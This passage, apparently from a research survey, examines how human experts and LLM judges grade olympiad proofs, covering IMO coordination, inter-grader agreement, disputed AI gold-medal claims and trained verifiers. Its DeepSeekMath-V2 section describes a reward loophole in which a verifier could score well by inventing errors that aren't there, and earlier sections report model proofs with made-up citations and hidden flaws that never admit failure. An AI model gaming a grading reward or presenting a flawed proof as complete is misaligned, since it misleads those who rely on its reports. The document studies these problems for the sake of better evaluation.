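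### Routes the grader did not expect

A reference solution helps with many of these flaws because it shows where the difficulty lies, but it helps less with a proof that takes another route, like Chen's for USAMO Problem 1. Petrov and colleagues collected 44 attempts at Problem 4, a geometry problem from the same contest. Nine were correct, and all nine used brute-force algebra and none of the geometric insights that lead to a short solution. A marking scheme built on those insights has no criteria for scoring the algebra. The grader has to check the algebra without the scheme and, if the attempt is incomplete, guess how close it came to a full proof.

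A grading scheme can allow for more than one approach. The one that Ma and colleagues print for Problem 2 accepts either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs as the basis for its key lemma. But a scheme can list only the approaches its writer thought of.

### Why length hurts

One bad step sinks a proof, so a grader who accepts it is vouching for every step. Suppose a checker goes through a correct proof of 40 steps and wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, each time independently. The chance that it raises no objection is

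$$0.99^{40}\approx 0.67,$$

so it rejects a third of correct proofs of this length. To bring that down to one in twenty, it would have to object wrongly to no more than about 0.13% of sound steps.

Forgiving one objection per proof lets through 94% of correct proofs, but it also lets through many more flawed ones. If a checker catches nine bad steps in ten, the strict rule of rejecting a proof after any objection passes about 7% of 40-step proofs with one fatal step. Forgiving one objection raises that to about 70%.

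A real checker's mistakes are correlated. A checker that misunderstands a definition may object wherever that definition appears, and if its false alarms are concentrated in a few proofs, more of the other proofs pass without one. Written proofs also aren't usually divided into 40 numbered steps. Still, the calculation explains why a checker that looks nearly perfect line by line can be unreliable on whole proofs.

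Human graders also miss errors. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges disagreed, it was usually because one had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have helped. *Brains vs. Bytes* contains a similar slip. To illustrate a calculation mistake, it shows a solver who squares an inequality instead of cubing it while looking for the largest value of $xyz$ when $x+y+z=6$. The paper's correction computes $2^3=8$ but then gives the bound as 27 instead of 8.

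### Why partial credit is harder than a verdict

A grader can fail a proof by finding one fatal flaw, but to decide whether it deserves 3 points or 5, the grader must also work out how much of the proof would remain if the flaw were repaired. In the $abc=1$ problem, the false claim that each number is at least 1 can be replaced with one line, and everything before it remains valid. DeepSeek-R1's reversed inequality looks like a smaller error, but repairing it requires going back to the first estimate.

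According to *RefGrader*, judging an incomplete proof is hard for a model in particular because it may be able to solve the problem in its own way but not complete the solver's approach. In that case, it can't tell whether the solver was close.

Experts also have no rule that settles how serious a mistake is. Mahdavi and colleagues write that some olympiad mistakes show a misunderstanding of basic concepts while others need only minor adjustment, and that no clear, objective criteria separate the two. The *RefGrader* evaluators used four levels for their own grading, from "incorrect" to "correct", because they expected the 0–7 scale to bring more inconsistency and much more work. Even when the mathematics is essentially complete, the choice between a 6 and a 7 can depend on the grader's taste.

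Marking schemes settle some of these cases in advance. In the scheme for Problem 2, a solver first shows that two polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, then deduces that a third has two zeros in a row, and finally proves a lemma that rules this out. A solver who stops after the first stage can score at most 3, and one whose lemma is flawed can score at most 5. These limits are easy to apply because the sound work comes first. The scheme has no rule for the reverse case, in which the solver gets the first stage wrong but makes no further errors. When Ma and colleagues examined their automated grader's larger errors, they found similar trouble with judging severity. The grader mistook broken arguments for minor lapses in justification, and sometimes deducted twice for one flaw.

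### Does fluent writing hide errors?

A student who fails an olympiad problem usually knows they have not found a solution, and the page shows a few observations and an abandoned attempt. Models seldom leave such signs. Dekoninck and colleagues analyzed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, of which only 114 contained an admission that the solver could not do the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the wrong answers to the research problems in First Proof as long, well-typeset and formally structured. It groups the failures into four patterns, but a follow-up test of two of them, made-up citations and "premise smuggling", covers only eight proofs from one small model.

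Graders may also carry over habits from teaching. Vatter observes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that students who can handle advanced material rarely make basic logical errors, while models often do. Advanced work is therefore fair evidence that a student got the simple steps right, but weaker evidence that a model did. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician reports that chatbots give clearly articulated arguments that tend to be right on standard topics but subtly wrong on cutting-edge ones.

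These are impressions, and none of these authors had the same graders judge student and model proofs with comparable errors. There is also contrary evidence. Petrov and colleagues found the well-organized proofs of o3-mini and o1-pro easier to follow than the chaotic ones of QwQ and Flash Thinking, and errors are easier to find in a proof the grader can follow. Many of the flaws reported in *Brains vs. Bytes* were blatant despite the proofs' polished layout. Fluency probably matters more now that crude errors are rarer, because the remaining errors are harder to notice.

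An automated grader can use a proof's style as a substitute for checking its mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a deliberately silly rule on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The rule accepts a proof only if it contains a row of three hyphens and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". OpenAI's models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tend to use these hyphens. The rule was right 65% of the time, but rejecting every proof would have been right about 64% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a small classifier that received only a numerical summary of each problem and proof and never checked a step. It was right 75% of the time, more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which had read the proofs.

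## How far do human experts agree on a proof's grade?

Researchers test an automated grader by comparing its marks with those of human experts, so the experts' mistakes count against the grader. If the experts are wrong about 5% of proofs, a grader that never made a mistake would appear to be right only 95% of the time. The experts' mistakes also make small differences between good graders hard to see. On a test set of 292 proofs, like the one from the Open Proof Corpus, a 5% error rate means about 15 wrong labels, enough to reverse the order of two graders whose results differ by only a few proofs.

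### How the IMO marks a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* set out its marking procedure, called coordination. Before the contest, a jury of team leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterward, each team's leader and deputy mark their own students' work, and coordinators supplied by the host country mark it independently. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives to agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain, who is in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury, which sets the score.

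Evan Chen, who writes as vEnhance, was an IMO coordinator in 2024 and 2025. Leaders make the best honest case for their students, and coordinators try to give the same marks for the same work across all teams (vEnhance, 2025, *IMO 2024 and 2025*). In practice, this is much friendlier than the joke Chen repeats, which calls coordination an "organized fight" with leaders as defense attorneys and coordinators as prosecutors.

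The coordinators have to write the marking scheme before seeing any student's work, so they start by solving the problem themselves. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, they classified every optimal strategy, which made planning much easier. The first draft of the scheme still took almost a day. Chen then spent several meetings mostly explaining to leaders what two items worth one point each meant.

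Problem 3 in 2025 shows what a marking scheme can leave out. It concerns functions $f$ from the positive integers to the positive integers such that $f(a)$ divides $b^a-f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all $a$ and $b$. The task is to find the smallest number $c$ for which every such function satisfies $f(n)\le cn$ for all $n$. The answer is 4, and a full solution needs an example showing that no smaller $c$ works.

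One natural attempt sets $f(n)=1$ for odd $n$ and $f(n)$ to four times the largest power of 2 that divides $n$ for even $n$. This gives $f(4)=16=4\cdot 4$, as required, but it also gives $f(2)=8$. With $a=b=2$, the number 8 would have to divide $2^2-8^8$, and it doesn't, because it divides $8^8$ but not $2^2$. Changing $f(2)$ to 4 fixes the example.

Some students submitted constructions whose only mistake was $f(2)=8$, and Chen wishes the scheme had covered them. The coordinators had instead spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that, as far as Chen knows, applied to no script. Nobody could dispute that the function fails at 2, but the coordinators had to decide how many points to deduct for such an easily repaired mistake and apply that decision to every student.

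The scheme for this problem was harsh, and Chen sometimes had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it was that strict. Conventions also change over time. In an older post, *Against exploitable rubrics*, vEnhance recalls that IMO and USAMO schemes were "fairly strict" a long time ago. The IMO's schemes are confidential, so an outsider can't look up the standard for a given year.

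### Who can award an AI a gold medal?

This secrecy became a problem when AI companies wanted to compare their models with students. Scientific American reported that in 2024 the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked Google DeepMind's solutions by the criteria used for human contestants and gave them 28 points, one short of gold.

Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed the next contest in an online forum a few weeks beforehand. Myers thought a proper comparison between models and students required using the same marking schemes for both. Since those schemes aren't public, he thought companies should already have been arranging for coordinators to mark their models' proofs after marking the students'.

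In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42 on the IMO, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI used its own graders. Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, said that three former IMO medalists independently graded each proof, as quoted in Zira Daily. Google DeepMind's results were "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators and experts", according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as quoted by the blogger Willison.

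Some of the contest's graders objected to the word "officially". *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer grader, calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is not the same as marking through channels that all the officials have endorsed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives at the closing party carrying laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. A coordinator who reads a proof this way has no team leader to contest the mark and no colleagues to help keep marks consistent.

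Neither post names the company with the laptops, and Google DeepMind may have had a more formal arrangement than these two graders knew about. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Google's announcement that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Scientific American reported that Dolinar also said publicly that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped. These statements are compatible because a grader can vouch for a proof without knowing how it was produced.

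The dispute raised little doubt about the mathematics. Both companies published their proofs, and commenters on the coordinator's post who read several of them thought they were complete. A complete proof should get 7 points under any sensible scheme.

The medals were less secure, because the cutoff for gold was exactly 35. One lost point on any of the five solved problems would have meant silver, and the coordinators marked at least one of those problems harshly. Three former medalists can recognize a valid proof, but without the marking scheme they can't know whether that year's coordinators would have taken off a point for a terse step. Selective reporting was also a problem. As the coordinator wrote in the post, the IMO publishes a student's mark even if it is zero, while a company with a poor result could have kept it quiet.

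Companies followed a more formal procedure in 2026. They received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, said the IMO organizers marked its model's solutions. Its model and one from Huawei both scored 42 out of 42. The article also mentions an investor who reported 42 points for each of four other models, but does not identify who marked them.

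### How often do two experts agree?

The figure of about 90% that papers on proof grading often quote comes from the Open Proof Corpus. Two judges graded roughly a tenth of its 5,062 proofs, and on 90.4% of these they agreed about whether the proof was correct. From this, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability $p$,

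$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,$$

which gives $p\approx 5\%$.

The true rate could be higher. Both judges can miss a well-hidden error, in which case they agree and the mistake goes unnoticed. Judges could also decline to grade proofs that were too convoluted or outside their expertise, so the figure probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

Some agreement is also due to chance. Since 43% of the proofs in the corpus are correct, two people who each marked 43% of them correct at random would agree about 51% of the time. The judges agreed 90.4% of the time, which is about four-fifths of the way from 51% to perfect agreement.

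Judges marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain but disagreed on almost 10% of the proofs that two people graded, so they were probably confident in most cases where they disagreed. This fits the finding that most disagreements arose because one judge missed an error, since people don't feel unsure about an error they haven't seen. A benchmark that sends only the "uncertain" proofs to a second judge would miss many of the wrong labels.

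Agreement on the 0–7 scale is lower. The best figures come from Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues' collection of solutions with planted errors. Two experts graded 48 solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems, where people had planted the errors in the solutions. In a separate check, two experts graded 50 solutions in which a language model had planted them.

| Agreement between two experts | Errors planted by people (48) | Errors planted by a model (50) |
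|---|---|---|
| Same score | 58% | 51% |
| Within one point | 85% | 100% |
| Within two points | 94% | 100% |
| Average difference | 0.62 points | 0.49 points |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The last row gives quadratic weighted kappa, the scale mentioned earlier, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It counts each disagreement as the square of the gap between the two scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. It then compares the total with the total expected from randomly shuffling one expert's scores among the solutions. A kappa of 0.76 means the experts' disagreement is about a quarter of the shuffled amount.

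The second pair of experts gave the same score less often than the first, but their kappa was slightly higher because they never differed by more than one point. The first pair differed by three points or more on about three of their 48 solutions, which lowered their kappa. Kappa therefore suits a benchmark that can tolerate small differences in partial credit but not large ones. Ospanov and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.70 between human and machine as acceptable for automated scoring in general education.

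These figures may overstate how far experts agree on proofs that solvers write themselves. Each solution starts as a correct reference proof, and the planted errors match particular deductions in the marking scheme. The experts therefore didn't have to score unfamiliar approaches, where a scheme helps least. However, the planted errors are subtle, which may have lowered agreement.

Graders agree much less when the scale is vague. *NaturalProver* (2022), an early study of model-written proofs, had people rate them on scales with descriptions such as "some gaps in reasoning" and "correct or nearly correct". Agreement across all the questions was only 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. That figure includes ratings of how useful a proof was, which is more a matter of taste, so it isn't a fair estimate of how far experts agree on correctness.

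### Settling disagreements, and what it costs

The usual remedy is to have two people grade the same proof and discuss any difference. Ma and colleagues did this for more than 40% of the solutions in their two datasets. Even with a marking scheme, their experts sometimes differed at first on scores from 1 to 6, which Ma and colleagues attribute to ambiguous wording and subjective judgment. The experts resolved these differences through discussion.

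Another option is to call in a third expert only when the first two disagree. If each expert errs independently on 5% of right-or-wrong verdicts, the third is needed for about one proof in ten. The final verdict is wrong for only about 0.7% of proofs, and each proof takes an average of 2.1 readings instead of one. The real improvement would be smaller, because experts tend to miss the same errors. Showing the third expert the objection that one of the others raised helps, since checking a suspected error is easier than finding it.

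Agreement with reconciled grades is also a different measure from agreement between experts. Two experts who each err on 5% of proofs agree about 90% of the time, but each agrees with a perfect set of grades 95% of the time. An LLM judge that agrees with carefully reconciled grades 90% of the time may therefore make twice as many mistakes as either expert, even though its agreement rate is about the same as the rate between the two experts.

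Showing experts an AI's judgment can also distort the comparison. Ma and colleagues' experts could look at an AI-generated judgment before grading. If this pulled their grades towards the AI's, an LLM judge tested against those grades would seem more accurate than it is.

Expert grading takes a lot of time. As a coordinator in 2024, Chen read scripts from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m., and the meetings with leaders began the next morning. The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus made about 5,570 gradings in four weeks, or about 430 each. Even working 40 hours a week, each judge would have had only about 22 minutes per proof.

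The blog post *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* mentions an AI job for IMO medalists that paid $65 an hour. At 20 minutes per proof, the 528 gradings in *Proof or Bluff?* would take 176 hours and cost about $11,400 at that rate. One pass of machine grading would cost at most about $43. The blog's author doubts that $65 an hour would attract gold medalists, who can choose between technology, finance and research.

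Experts are even scarcer for advanced topics. Most former olympiad contestants can follow an olympiad proof in any of the contest's subjects, because the problems need little specialized knowledge. But even at the undergraduate level, Dekoninck and colleagues had to exclude some of their judges from grading problems in the Open Proof Corpus. A research proof may need a grader who works in that exact field, so First Proof had to bring in specialists to referee just ten problems.

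### Do experts disagree about validity or about points?

Mathematicians may agree about which proofs are valid and disagree only about how many points to give. The function with $f(2)=8$ supports this view, since everyone can check that it fails and only the penalty is open to debate. The disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus also support it, because a judge who overlooked a false step can check it and change the verdict once the other judge points it out. Such disagreements come from oversights, and more careful reading reduces them.

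But skipped steps are different, because how much a proof can leave out depends on the reader. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus settled such cases partly by following grading instructions. Dekoninck and colleagues refined these instructions to deal with ambiguities and edge cases after a trial in which four of the judges graded about 300 proofs, many of them twice. The 90.4% agreement rate therefore applies to people with similar olympiad backgrounds who followed the same detailed rules. None of these studies asked, say, an olympiad coach and a journal referee to grade the same proofs without shared rules, so nobody knows how far agreement would fall.

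The evidence supports the first view once a benchmark has specified who the reader is and what a proof can leave out. Until then, two careful experts can disagree about whether a proof is complete without either being mistaken. Agreement also depends on the passing mark. If one expert gives a proof a 5 and another gives it a 6, only one of them would pass it under Grayzel's threshold, but both would pass it under the Open Proof Corpus's rules.

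## How does an LLM judge grade a proof?

Human experts agree most when they work from the same documents and the same rules about omissions. An LLM judge receives these documents and rules as text in its prompt. The judge is often a general-purpose model with no special training in grading, so its marks depend on the choice of model and the contents of the prompt.

### One grading call

In the fullest prompt that Ma and colleagues tested, the judge receives the problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and the submitted proof. They tell the judge to put the validity of the reasoning first, then any conditions in the problem, then the marking scheme, and finally the reference solution. A claim earns credit only if the proof justifies it. If the proof uses a different valid method, the judge should match its steps to the items in the scheme that serve the same purpose.

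The judge returns three parts, each in its own pair of tags: a whole-number score from 0 to 7, an assessment that explains the score, and a list of specific errors. For the sample proof of USAMO 2025 Problem 1 that never bounds the number of digits, a good response would give a score of 6, credit the first three rows of the scheme in full in the assessment, and list the missing inequality as an error.

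A program then finds the score tag and records the number. It ignores the assessment, so a benchmark score can include marks given for bad reasons. Some responses run out of space or contain no readable score. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts a judgment only if it ends with a score the program can read.

For reference-free grading, Ma and colleagues replace the two documents with general descriptions of the marks. A 3 or 4, for example, means partial progress with significant errors or missing steps.

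Other projects use similar prompts. Luong and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro the same kinds of documents in their ProofAutoGrader, although they relied on human experts for their main results. The MathArena prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* shares much of its wording with Ma and colleagues' prompts, but it contradicts itself by requiring the judge to follow the marking scheme and also describing the scheme as advisory. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trains a small model to write proofs, compares five grading prompts from earlier work, one of which has the same contradiction.

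### What ProofGrader tested

To find out which of these choices matter, Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and three experts graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. When two experts graded the same proof, their grades were within one point 87.5% of the time.

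Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes. It was instructed to treat the official solution as correct, give at least 4 points to the main idea, and list observations that earn no points. Two experts chose this setup by rating drafts from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's). They preferred Gemini's drafts to o3's, and slightly preferred drafts written without examples of good schemes in the prompt. In the second trial, both experts gave 35 of 36 drafts a 2 or a 3.

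Their main complaint was that many of Gemini's draft marking schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. The drafts also tended to follow the official solution. For one problem, the contest's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student proved. Gemini's scheme gave it for completing steps of the official proof, so a student who proved a weaker bound by another method could lose points.

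Ma and colleagues then compared judges by their mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's mark $\hat y_i$ and the experts' mark $y_i$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{435}\sum_{i=1}^{435}|\hat y_i-y_i|.$$

A mark two points too high and a mark two points too low each count as an error of 2, so they don't cancel out. The table gives the error for six models with different documents in the prompt.

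| Judge | No documents | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A judge that gives every proof the same mark without reading it is a useful baseline. The experts' marks had a mean of 2.38 and a median of 1, according to Ma and colleagues' conference poster, so giving every proof 1 point would produce an error between 1.38 and 2.38. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had larger errors than that when they had no documents. The output format may have hurt GPT-4o in particular, because it has no hidden reasoning stage and had to print its score before writing any analysis.

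The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme improved only o3's grading and made the other five models slightly worse, though most of these differences are small compared with the margins of error. Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than which of these documents it receives. Their table gives little support for this, since DeepSeek-R1's grades with a marking scheme were closer to the experts' grades than o3's were without one.

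ProofGrader, the judge they chose, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median score. Its marks differ from the experts' by 0.926 points on average. About 78% of its marks are within one point. The other 22% are off by at least two and account for at least 48% of the total error. It marks too high about as often as too low, so its average mark is almost exactly the experts' average.

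The repeated runs contribute little to that result. A single run had an average error of 0.981, and the best of the five had an error of 0.944. Taking the median mainly protects against a run that happens to have an unusually large error.

Asking the judge to work in stages gave mixed results. When the models decided whether a proof was correct and listed its mistakes before scoring it, o4-mini's scoring error fell from 1.37 to 1.25, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Having the judge criticize its own assessment before giving a final verdict helped neither model much.

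The figure of 0.926 depends on the marking schemes and on which models wrote the proofs. When Gemini wrote a new set of marking schemes from the same prompt, the error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 to 1.16, so part of the original agreement came from the judge and the experts having read the same scheme. On proofs by two much weaker models, ProofGrader's error was only 0.43, because about 70% of those proofs deserved zero and were easy to grade.

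### Picking the best of sixteen proofs

A judge can also choose among several attempts at the same problem. For this test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464. Each judge then picked the proof it had scored highest for each problem. According to Ma and colleagues, ProofGrader's picks had an average expert mark of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for an o3 judge that could answer only "correct" or "incorrect". Always choosing the experts' top-rated proof would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader thus closed 78% of the gap between the binary judge's picks and the experts' top-rated proofs.

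A binary judge cannot choose between two proofs that it labels the same. It also gives no credit for nearly complete work. Ma and colleagues describe a proof for IMO 2025 Problem 4 that an expert and the 0–7 judge both marked 6, but the binary judge rejected it because of an incorrect inequality and a false side claim.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers*, a later paper by Mahdavi and colleagues, complicates this finding. It repeated the test on the same 29 problems and 60 others, using two open models and averaging 32 judgments per proof. Binary and 0–7 grading identified correct proofs about equally well, but 0–7 grading was better at finding the best of the incorrect ones. Binary grading probably did about as well on correct proofs because the average of 32 yes-or-no verdicts is a fraction, which separates proofs that a single verdict would leave tied. The set of 29 problems is also small,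 so one problem changes the result by more than three percentage points.

### Why a reference solution helps, and how it can mislead

Without documents, judges tend to give marks that are too high. Ma and colleagues found that without them, o3's marks were 0.92 points too high on average, with the largest excess on bad proofs. The excess was also larger, at 1.4 points, on problems that o3 could not solve well itself. A judge that has no correct solution to work from has trouble telling whether an unfinished proof has reached the hard part.

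Two o3 judges graded a proof that o3 wrote for Putnam 2022 Problem B5. The judge with the reference solution and marking scheme identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave 1 point, while the judge without them called the proof essentially correct and gave 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two judges differed most and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

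The same documents can lead a judge to mark down a correct proof that uses a different method. A judge that used the scheme by Petrov and colleagues as a checklist would give Chen's complete proof of USAMO 2025 Problem 1 at most 4 points out of 7, because the proof does not include a step worth 3.

Ma and colleagues' comparison of grading instructions gives some indirect evidence of the danger that a judge will mark down a correct proof for being different. When told to follow the scheme strictly and penalize departures from it, o3 gave marks that averaged 0.30 points below the experts'. Under flexible instructions, its average nearly matched theirs. Strict instructions helped Gemini and o4-mini, which otherwise gave marks that were too high. These averages cover all proofs, so they don't show how often a judge marked down a correct proof for being different.

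### RefGrader builds the marking scheme first

One remedy is to give the judge a reference solution that resembles the submitted proof. *RefGrader* starts from many correct solutions posted on Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then carries out five steps, each in a separate call:

1. It sorts the reference solutions into groups that use similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the submitted proof.
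3. It breaks the matching reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among those steps, which produces a marking scheme.
5. It looks for errors in the submitted proof, both directly and by checking for contradictions with the reference, and then applies the scheme.

Only the second and fifth steps depend on the submitted proof, so a benchmark can run the others in advance and reuse the results for every solver.

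*RefGrader* includes several versions of the procedure. One grades with the matched reference alone, without a marking scheme. Another estimates how hard each main idea is to think of and gives harder ideas more points. A third awards points for milestones, meaning intermediate results that a proof can reach by any method. The table shows mean absolute error on a sample of MathArena's IMO and USAMO 2025 proofs and on 90 proofs of IMO Shortlist problems.

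| Grader | IMO and USAMO proofs | Shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matched reference and scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Scheme weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Difficulty and milestones together | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Giving the judge the reference solution alone made little difference on the contest proofs. Most of the improvement came from turning that solution into a marking scheme. This matches Ma and colleagues' result, even though no human checked the schemes here. Combining difficulty ratings with milestones did worse than using either alone, probably because the ratings are specific to one solution and milestones are not.

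The single-call grader almost never gave a score below 3, so it couldn't separate a proof with some progress from one with none. Averaging several single-call grades did not match the improvement from the extra steps. Those steps seem to work because they create a new document for the judge to use, whereas in Ma and colleagues' staged procedures the judge only reconsidered material it already had.

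The experiment does not show how much the matching step contributes, because every multi-step version uses it and none gives the judge a randomly chosen reference solution instead.

### Training a judge on expert grades

A developer can also train a model to grade. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, called a verifier, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The verifier doesn't need a reference solution, so it can grade attempts at problems that nobody has solved.

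They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

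$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

provided that the response has the required format. An exact match earns 1. Giving 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 earns 0.5, and passing it with a 1 earns nothing.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving it 0 and inventing an error that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses too, and used those grades to train a second model, a meta-verifier. It checks whether the errors that the verifier names are real and whether they justify the score. The reward then becomes

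$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with an entirely invented reason now earns nothing.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the rise may not reflect better analysis, because training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the same meta-verifier.

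Because checking a reported error is easier than finding one, Shao and colleagues could automate the labeling of new proofs. The verifier writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every reported problem several times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof gets that lowest score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or dropped from the training set. This procedure replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

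In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of rewarding good reasons. They trained an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on about 2,000 expert annotations of university-level proofs. The table shows the results on 94 test proofs as they added each part of their method.

| Version of the judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
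| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More annotated hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the reasons raised the rejection rate by about five percentage points, which is a few proofs in a set this small. Fixing an imbalance in the training data helped more. Most of the annotated proofs were wrong, so the judge had learned to reject too many proofs until Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 repaired ones. The final version beat GPT-5.5, which accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones. But the judge was trained on proofs of the benchmark's own problems, so this result is better evidence that it can grade new proofs of those problems than that it can grade proofs of new problems.

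Kong and colleagues also found that LLM judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. On their full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' annotations.

Expert annotations are expensive, and *LeanPRM* avoids them by using the proof assistant Lean to label individual steps. Training on these labels raised a small model's accuracy at labeling steps from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training the same model on PRM800K, an older set of step labels, raised it only to 60.3%. The test steps come from the same project as the Lean-labeled training data, which favors the model trained on that data.

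### Does training teach mathematics or strictness?

Mahdavi and colleagues found some evidence that a trained judge may learn what a good proof looks like without getting better at checking one. They trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, on proofs from the Open Proof Corpus and rewarded it when its verdict matched the human one.

Before training, the judge's reliability depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Among the recent olympiad proofs that it passed, 23% were correct under one prompt, compared with 58% under a stricter one. Training nearly removed this difference, changing the figures to 54% and 50%.

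They then gave the judge solutions to short-answer problems, half of which had the right answer. A judge that passes a solution with a wrong answer has certainly made a mistake, so this test doesn't depend on human graders. Before training, 60% of the solutions the judge passed under the first prompt had the right answer. Afterward, 63% did, a difference within the noise. But the judge now passed only 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%. It had become much stricter but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect it had learned to detect missing justifications.

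The experiment was fairly small, with about 3,000 training proofs and some errors in the human labels. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's larger program had the same result.

The study also found that a reference solution or marking scheme barely helped, and sometimes hurt, which seems to contradict Ma and colleagues and *RefGrader*. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Mahdavi and colleagues mostly measured whether a judge could identify correct proofs, while the other two measured how far off its scores were on the 0–7 scale, where a marking scheme helps more.

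### What more computation buys

Every grading method so far can use more computation by judging the same proof repeatedly. Suppose a judge spots a subtle error in only 30% of its passes. If the passes are independent, requiring all eight of eight passes to accept the proof would catch the error 94% of the time. But if the judge also rejects a sound proof in 5% of its passes, the same rule would reject about a third of sound proofs.

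Real passes are far from independent. In Kong and colleagues' test, the trained judge accepted 81.4% of valid proofs before the eight-pass rule. If each pass independently had that chance of accepting any valid proof, all eight would have accepted only 19%. They actually accepted 79.4%, so the passes mostly gave the same verdicts. This agreement keeps the rule from rejecting too many sound proofs, but it also limits how many new errors the extra passes can find.

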